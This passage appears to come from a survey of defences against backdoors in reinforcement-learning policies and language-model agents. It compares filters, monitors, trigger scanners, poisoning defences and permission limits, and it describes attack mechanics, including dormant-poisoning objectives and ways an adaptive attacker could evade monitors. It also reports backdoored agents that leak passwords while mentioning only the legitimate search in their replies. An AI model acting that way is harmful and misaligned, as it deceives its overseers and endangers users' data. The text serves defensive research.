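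The guarantee therefore assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. Under that assumption, Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered policy comes within ε of the best possible return with on the order of D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) clean samples, where D is the number of values in a state. For four Breakout frames of 84 × 84 pixels, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is about 2.8 trillion samples, ignoring constants. The filter can work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

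The missing Breakout tile that Vyas and colleagues used as a trigger got past this filter because tiles also disappear in normal play, so the pixels there vary and the safe subspace includes them. A flat subspace is also larger than the set of real states, so it can include a gap in the tiles that the game never produces. Keeping more or fewer directions in the subspace barely helped, even with 32,768 clean samples.

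The filter can also harm normal performance. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, it cut the return without triggers by 46% to 61% in three Atari games. Their timing test used only ten clean episodes for the filter, so too little data may explain part of this loss.

### How much of the trigger lies outside

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applied the projection to a mobile-network controller that an operator might buy from an outside vendor. A state holds 20 readings of each of eight quantities, such as signal strength and error rate, and the filter keeps 20 of the state's 160 directions. The agent can either maintain or degrade the service.

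When triggers were confined to the discarded directions, the filter restored all of the return lost to backdoors from four attacks, a result the design nearly guarantees. In the more useful test, the trigger changed the readings in a natural way. The table's second column is the length of the part of the trigger outside the subspace, divided by the trigger's total length. The last column is for an autoencoder trained only on clean data, a network that compresses and reconstructs each observation.

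| Backdoor | Share outside | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The autoencoder probably does better because it can learn a curved set of normal states. Uddin and colleagues didn't test it against a trigger that closely imitates normal readings, and all their data came from recordings of one network scenario.

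The projection needs calibration data that can be trusted to be clean. When a tenth of that data contained the natural-looking triggers, recovery for the BadRL attack fell from 99.9% to zero, because the projection had learned to treat the trigger as normal.

### Predicting what the agent should observe

*Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) predicts the current state from the previous state and action. If the observation is too far from the prediction, the agent acts on the prediction instead.

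A small error in the predicted state can cause a large error in the action, so Chen and colleagues train the predictor on two goals. The predicted state should be close to the real one, and the policy should choose a similar action in both. For one agent, adding the second goal increased the average error in the state from 0.17 to 0.31 but reduced the error in the action from 0.35 to 0.08.

Two backdoored agents were tested on the hopping-robot task, one trained for 500,000 steps and the other for 800,000. Without triggers, they scored 1,523 and 2,994, respectively. The table gives their scores when the trigger appeared for one or two steps in every 20.

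| Protection | One step in 20 | Two steps in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,247 / 998 | 112 / 64 |
| Predictor trained on states | 1,526 / 2,214 | 113 / 679 |
| Predictor trained on states and actions | 1,516 / 3,113 | 1,341 / 3,085 |

Predicting two steps in a row is harder because the second prediction starts from the first instead of a real observation. A sticker that stays in view for several seconds would force the agent to act on a long chain of predictions, and Chen and colleagues didn't test this case. The predictor would also likely accept a trigger that develops as the environment normally would.

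### Watching the network's activity

An owner can also let the trigger reach the policy and block the action it causes. Plan2Cleanse does this by replanning around triggers it has already found. Other methods monitor for unusual behaviour and do not require the trigger to be identified first.

Vyas and colleagues monitor 64 neurons in the policy network. They record each neuron's normal activation range, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, over 10,000 clean episodes. The detector raises an alarm when too many activations fall outside their ranges. In LavaWorld, with the lava cross as the trigger, it caught 92% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones.

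These figures are for the best of nine detectors, each tried with 80 alarm thresholds. An owner without triggered episodes couldn't tell which detector and threshold work best. The detector also classified whole episodes, so the result doesn't show that the alarm comes before the agent reaches the lava. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person after an alarm, but they didn't test this.

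### Replacing suspicious actions

BehaviorGuard, the method of Yu and colleagues, monitors the policy's action probabilities. At each step it computes

½ Σ_k ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²

where p_k is the current probability of action k, and μ_k and σ_k are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose a driver normally merges left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 score 4, while 0.02 and 0.98 score about 310. The averages don't depend on the traffic, so a driver with a good reason to merge right would also get a high score.

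BehaviorGuard treats a step as suspicious if its score exceeds 95% of clean scores. After five suspicious steps in a row, it starts replacing actions, each with a probability of 50%. If clean steps were independent, the chance of five in a row all being flagged would be about three in ten million. Neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real chance must be higher.

The table shows how much of the lost performance each method recovered. BIRD, by Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the trigger in a clean environment and then retrains the policy.

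| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, BackdooRL and MARNet | 88% | 107% | 105% |
| Bounded rewards | 64% | 72% | 109% |
| Sequence of patches, single agent | 74% | 88% | 98% |
| Sequence of actions, cooperative team | 82% | 84% | 95% |

It's hard to understand how BehaviorGuard recovers so much performance. When it replaces an action, it uses the most common action at the same time step in clean runs, whatever the current state. In a driving task, the most common action eight seconds into clean runs could be wrong for the current traffic. The agent also takes its own action about half the time while the trigger remains. Yet the protected Breakout agent scored 518 with triggers, compared with 445 for the unprotected agent without them. Yu and colleagues attribute recovery above 100% to a regularising effect. A test with random replacement actions would show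 whether it matters that the replacements come from clean runs.

It's also unclear how the method works for robots. The paper reports good results for humanoids with continuous actions, even though the score requires a list of actions and the paper leaves continuous actions to future work.

### Measuring uncertainty at each step

*PolicyGuard* needs only the agent's observations and actions. It trains a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, on 20,000 clean episodes. The uncertainty is usually low for situations like those in the training data and high for unfamiliar ones, so high uncertainty at a step suggests that a backdoor trigger caused the agent's action.

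PolicyGuard uses a model built for complete episodes but must raise an alarm before an episode ends. It therefore appends the endings of many recorded episodes to the events so far, computes the uncertainty of the current step in each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

| Backdoor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image patch, learned (TrojDRL) | 0.856 |
| Opponent's moves, learned (BackdooRL) | 0.859 |
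| Image patch, hard-coded | 0.868 |
| Opponent's moves, hard-coded | 0.878 |
| Q-Incept, Pong and Breakout | 0.843 and 0.864 |

Hard-coded backdoors defeat a search for the trigger, but they don't affect PolicyGuard because it examines only behaviour. The tests used only the first four steps after each trigger. These agents usually needed at least seven harmful steps to fail, so an alarm could come before the failure.

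False alarms are the bigger problem. Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard detected 75% to 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones. An agent that braked at every alarm would brake about 20 times in a clean 200-step episode. PolicyGuard only raises alarms, so the owner must decide how to respond. The paper's proof that triggered steps are more uncertain assumes that they lie further from the clean data, which an attacker would try to prevent.

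### Choosing between the methods

The table combines results from different studies, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | Clean data | Triggers it handled in tests | Change in normal return | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | None | Patches, opponents' moves | Little or no loss | Acts after failures; 6.75 hours in Yu's test | Retrained clean agents lost little or nothing |
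| Projection | Trusted runs | Triggers outside the subspace | 46–61% loss in Yu's test | 5.6 times the normal running time | Filters every step |
| Recover Triggered States | 50,000 steps | One or two altered steps | Not reported | One prediction per step | Not reported |
| Activation detector | 10,000 episodes | Cross of lava squares | Takes no action | Judges whole episodes | 3% of episodes |
| BehaviorGuard | 1,000 episodes in the timing test | Patches, sequences, other agents' moves | Little or no loss | Five steps; 18% more running time | 5% of steps, before requiring five in a row |
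| PolicyGuard | 20,000 episodes | Patches, opponents' moves | Takes no action | Can warn at the current step | About 10% of steps |

SHINE is the only option for an owner with no trusted environment. If a single bad action could be disastrous, neither BehaviorGuard nor SHINE is suitable, because BehaviorGuard has a five-step delay and SHINE needs failures to work from. PolicyGuard can warn early enough, but this helps only if the agent has a safe fallback that is practical to use often.

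### Attackers who know the defence

Only the SHINE and PolicyGuard papers include tests against an attacker who adapts to the defense. Because SHINE looks for a trigger in a fixed position, Yuan and colleagues tried one that changes position. They couldn't implant it properly in Pong, where it lowered the score by 30.3% in the targeted attack and 1.2% in the untargeted one, so the test gives little evidence of whether SHINE would have stopped a working version. They left attacks on SHINE's method of identifying the trigger to future work.

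Vyas and colleagues likewise designed the missing tile to violate the projection filter's assumption. Yu and colleagues haven't tested BehaviorGuard against an attacker who tries to keep the score low. An attacker might evade its rule even more simply by showing the trigger for fewer than five steps at a time. BadRL already works with brief, well-timed triggers.

PolicyGuard was tested against two adaptive attacks. In two-player games, the attacker chose harmful actions so close to normal ones that their uncertainty matched that of clean behaviour. The backdoor failed at poisoning rates up to 40%. At higher rates it worked, but the agent won fewer ordinary games and its triggered actions became easy to detect again.

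In Breakout, the attacker instead designed an image trigger to minimise the uncertainty. PolicyGuard still reached an AUC of 0.837, but it used a model retrained after the attacker had finished. That order is realistic because an owner trains the detector after receiving the policy. But an attacker could train several such detectors in advance and search for a trigger that evades them all. The paper didn't test this.

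## Defending language-model agents

A monitor for a reinforcement learning policy can compare each action with clean runs of the same task. A language-model agent rarely does the same task twice, so its owner has fewer clean runs for comparison. The owner can still check the training data, test or repair the model before release, and limit what the agent's tool calls can do.

### Filtering the training data

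Provenance records also help defend language-model agents. For recordings of agents at work, the records have to list the websites and tools the agent used as well as who made the recordings, because in one of the attacks by Boisvert and colleagues, the developer's own teacher model produced the poisoned recordings.

Filters that inspect the content of pretraining data can fairly easily catch the staged conversations that Hu and colleagues inserted, because they can search for known chat formats. The declarations, which state the rule in ordinary prose, are harder to catch because genuine documentation also contains many sentences that link a file path to an install command. A filter would need information about how the software works to recognise the false ones.

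The attack may be detectable because all the declarations for a backdoor contain the same download address. A developer who counted the unrelated pages recommending a script from each address might notice that half a million recommend one from the same obscure address. Hu and colleagues didn't test this or any other filter.

They argue that a filter must catch almost every poisoned document, but their results suggest that a weaker one would still help. With the rare-string trigger, 20.0% of prompts produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts when 0.1% of tokens were poisoned. That share fell to 0.8% when 0.01% were poisoned, the rate that would remain after a filter caught 90% of the poison. They didn't test the more effective ordinary-text trigger at lower rates.

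### Why good test scores aren't enough

Ordinary benchmarks can miss a backdoor because, like clean post-training, they don't include the trigger. The largest poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' study averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. As finished agents, they got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

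The test setup can also hide a backdoor, such as the one Syros and colleagues tied to a particular tool. Their benchmark configuration of Claude Code removes most of its roughly 40 tools, and a tester who did the same could easily remove the one the backdoor depends on. They recommend testing a model in the harness its owner will use.

### Dormant poisoning

In dormant poisoning, a model acts safely when it is released and takes the harmful action only after the user fine-tunes it on harmless data, so even a perfect test of the released model can miss the attack. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) extended this attack from text to agents' actions.

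Let θ be the released model's weights, and let θ′ be the weights after a few simulated steps of fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. For each input s, the attacker chooses a safe action a and a harmful action a⁺, and minimises the average of

−λ₁ log π_θ(a | s) − λ₂ log π_θ′(a⁺ | s) − λ₃ log π_{θ+ε}(a⁺ | s)

The first term makes the released model choose the safe action. The second makes the fine-tuned model choose the harmful one. The third does the same after a random change ε to the weights, so that the attack also works with fine-tuning data the attacker didn't foresee. The λs set the balance between the terms.

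Fine-tuning replaces the trigger, so this isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. For language agents, the inputs came from a collection of prompt injection tests, and the harmful action was typically obeying the injected instruction. Multimodal agents, which operate a computer from screenshots, faced risks such as phishing pages.

Lee and colleagues put three harmful behaviours into each model. After only 100 fine-tuning steps on eight examples each, the rate of harmful actions rose from at most 1.0% to at least 97.3% in two language agents, and from about 10% to more than 80% in two multimodal agents. The rate also rose on tools and kinds of risk that the attacker had not trained on.

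Fine-tuning on unpoisoned data can weaken safety too. In a chat model, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 9.5%, while fine-tuning on poisoned data raised it to 61.5%. Lee and colleagues don't report this comparison for agents.

The behaviour shows up in ordinary safety tests once fine-tuning activates it, so the owner can check for it by fine-tuning a spare copy of the model and rerunning the tests. This check would not reveal an attack that also needed a secret trigger.

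### Previewing each training step

Lee and colleagues' defence, LookAhead, uses the attacker's need for a safe-looking release. Before fine-tuning, the owner collects about 50 harmful inputs and records the model's response to each. The model also writes a harmless version of each input. At every training step, the defence then does the following:

1. It calculates the weights θ̂ that the next step would roughly produce.
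2. It checks whether θ̂ makes a recorded response less likely for the harmful input, or more likely for the harmless version.
3. It adds a penalty only if one of these has happened.

For one example, the penalty is proportional to

max(0, ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀)) + max(0, ℓ̃(θ₀) − ℓ̃(θ̂))

where θ₀ is the released model, ℓ is the negative log probability of the recorded response to the harmful input, and ℓ̃ is the same for the harmless version. If a refusal had a probability of 0.9 at release and the next step would lower it to 0.6, the first term is about 0.41. If the step would raise it to 0.95, the first term is zero. The second term keeps the model from refusing everything. Without the harmless versions, a chat model refused 25.6% of harmless requests, compared with 2.0% with them.

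The table gives the rate of harmful actions and then the score on ordinary tasks, each averaged over two benchmarks, in per cent.

| Agent | At release | After ordinary fine-tuning | With LookAhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (language) | 14.0 / – | 93.9 / 85.9 | 3.5 / 85.5 |
| Granite-4.2-8B (language) | 13.2 / – | 90.2 / 73.5 | 13.0 / 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (multimodal) | 23.3 / – | 80.3 / 70.0 | 14.2 / 68.9 |
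| Qwen3-VL-8B (multimodal) | 8.3 / – | 64.5 / 67.7 | 0.0 / 67.9 |

The defence barely affected ordinary performance, but it doesn't guarantee a safe agent. On one of the two benchmarks, the protected Granite agent still took the harmful action in 26% of cases, the same rate as at release. Lisa, an older defence, gave Granite a lower average rate of harmful actions (10.0%) but reduced its score on ordinary tasks to 62.5%.

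The recorded responses also have to be mostly safe. When the experimenters replaced a quarter of them with harmful ones, the multimodal agent's rate on the main benchmark rose from 6.4% to 20.8%. When they replaced half, it reached 49.1%. A separate model judged only 78% of that agent's original recorded responses safe.

LookAhead took 3.16 seconds per training step, 17% more than the fastest of the four other defences. Lee and colleagues don't report the time for fine-tuning without a defence, so it's unclear how much time LookAhead adds. They also don't test an attacker who includes LookAhead in the simulated fine-tuning.

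### Reconstructing the trigger

A conventional backdoor may leave its trigger in the model's memory. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs only the model's files:

1. It gives the model just the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples.
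2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string before ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. With a real trigger, the model pays little attention to it when processing the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes more predictable and differs from the normal answer.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

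According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of six models backdoored to insert insecure code, but neither test involved an agent.

The scanner may have more trouble with a backdoor like Kerkoporta. The trigger is in a tool result, and Syros and colleagues train the model only on its own turns, so the model never learns to reproduce the text around the trigger. Its reasoning acknowledges the trigger but doesn't repeat the keyword in the example they print.

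### Looking inside the model

Another approach compares a suspect model's activations with those of a trusted model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't trigger the backdoor, the clean model doesn't learn it. The tester then looks for other prompts on which the two models differ.

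The method found useful clues in eight backdoored chat models. It ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, and scored 0.40 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. However, the experimenters had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, so a tester with a less suitable set of prompts might find nothing. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the memory-based scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison.

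False alarms can make a detector useless. In a first test of eight models, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models but also all five clean ones. *EntropyScan* (2026) had much better results with vision-language models by measuring how the models' attention spreads over an image.

Most of these detectors have not been tested on agents, and the two results from agents are discouraging. Boisvert and colleagues found that a detector based on a model's weights failed. Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of an agent's output with those from a reference model, and found that methods designed for standalone models did not transfer directly. Planning, retrieved text and tool results also affect those probabilities, which can hide the backdoor's effect on them.

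| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models without tools | Found 36 of 41; flagged 0 of 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Chat models | Ranked related prompts better than chance |
| *EntropyScan* | Vision-language models | Found 97.3% of 96; flagged none of 96 clean models |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Language models | Found 3 of 3; flagged 5 of 5 clean models |
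| Weight-based detector, tested by Boisvert and colleagues | Agents | Failed |
| Output probabilities, tested by Feng and colleagues | Agents | Did not transfer directly |

Finding a sign of the trigger doesn't reveal how to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a trigger made language models switch from English to French or German. Many internal features reliably detected the trigger, but turning them off rarely stopped the models from switching languages.

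### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

A model's owner may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a two-step method on a tool-calling agent with 8 billion parameters. The owner first trains the model to have a new backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

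In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% survived fully, 10% survived in part, and in 19% the attacker's trigger now caused the owner's chosen action. Huang and colleagues give detailed results after both steps for 40 runs. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of them. The best version trained the model to continue the user's task when it encountered the known trigger. It worked in 21 of 22 runs and lowered performance on normal tasks by about 4 percentage points.

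When the model had up to four backdoors, the first step alone removed only 36% of them, but both steps together removed 19 of 21.

These are the most encouraging results of any repair method tested on agents. However, the experimenters built the attacker's and the owner's backdoors from the same short list of triggers and actions, using similar training data. A real attacker's backdoor might have much less in common with the owner's. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's internal activity, although the agent no longer acted on it.

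Ordinary fine-tuning was a much worse defense in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025). After three passes through 3,000 general chat examples, a database agent's backdoor still worked 93% of the time.

### Comparing the request, the reasoning and the action

Li and colleagues' own defence, ReAgent, looks for contradictions while the agent works. At each step, the agent's model checks whether the action matches the reasoning before it. When the task is finished, the model reconstructs the user's request from the reasoning alone and compares it with the real request. The first check should catch a backdoor that changes only the action, and the second should catch one that also changes the reasoning.

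The table gives the range over three older models and both kinds of backdoor.

| Task | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Web shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

ReAgent's check against the user's request comes only after the task is complete, so it may detect an attack, such as deleting files, too late to prevent it. The defense also relies on the suspect model to judge itself, and an attacker could train the model to approve the payload.

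Some harmful actions don't contradict the user's request. Li and colleagues note that buying one particular brand is consistent with a request for sneakers, even if the backdoor caused the choice. Stricter checking would catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms. ReAgent already flagged some clean runs because the reconstructed request had "within my price range" in place of the user's figure.

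Cleaning the request before the agent reads it fails when the trigger is an ordinary word that the request needs. Rephrasing can't remove "sneakers", for example, without changing what the user is asking for. A filter that ranks words by how much they reduce a sentence's fluency placed a nonsense trigger first, but placed ordinary trigger words about 21st on average.

Separate guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs or actions for harm, have the same difficulty with context. For example, sending customer data to a server may be part of the agent's task or theft, depending on who controls the server. Boisvert and colleagues tested four of these models, and none reliably stopped their attacks.

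### Limiting what a triggered call can do

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage a backdoor can do, even if no one has detected it. Suppose a backdoor makes a bug-fixing agent try to send the company's passwords to an outsider in 90 of 100 triggered runs. If the agent works from a developer's account that can read the passwords and connect to any website, all 90 attempts succeed.

The owner then moves the agent to an isolated machine with a copy of the code and no passwords. The machine can connect only to the site that supplies software packages, and a person must approve the agent's changes before they reach the real project. The model still makes the call in 90 of 100 triggered runs, because its weights are the same. But it has no passwords to send and can't reach the outsider's server, so leaks fall from 90 to zero.

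Other payloads would be affected differently:

| Triggered action | From the developer's account | On the isolated machine |
|---|---|---|
| Send passwords to an outsider | Passwords leak | Nothing leaks |
| Delete all files | The developer loses work | The owner makes a new copy |
| Add a subtle flaw to the code | The flaw may reach users | The flaw reaches users if the reviewer misses it |

The attack in the last row is the hardest to prevent because changing code is the agent's job. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent without open network access could still delete data, change permissions or send secrets through an approved email tool. Permissions therefore have to cover each kind of action, though a shopping agent with a strict spending limit can still buy the attacker's brand.

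Hu and colleagues recommend human confirmation for high-risk actions. The person confirming needs to see the exact tool call, because in Syros and colleagues' example the agent runs the payload alongside a legitimate search and mentions only the search in its final reply. If the agent asked before opening every file, people would soon click "approve" out of habit, so it makes more sense to ask only before it deletes data, spends money or sends something externally. Neither group measured how much harm such limits prevent or how much they slow normal work.

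Blocked calls are also worth recording, along with the agent's context. If a bug-fixing agent tries to contact an unknown server, the owner can give the same context to a trusted model. If that model just continues fixing the bug, a backdoor is more likely than a prompt injection, and the saved context probably contains the trigger.
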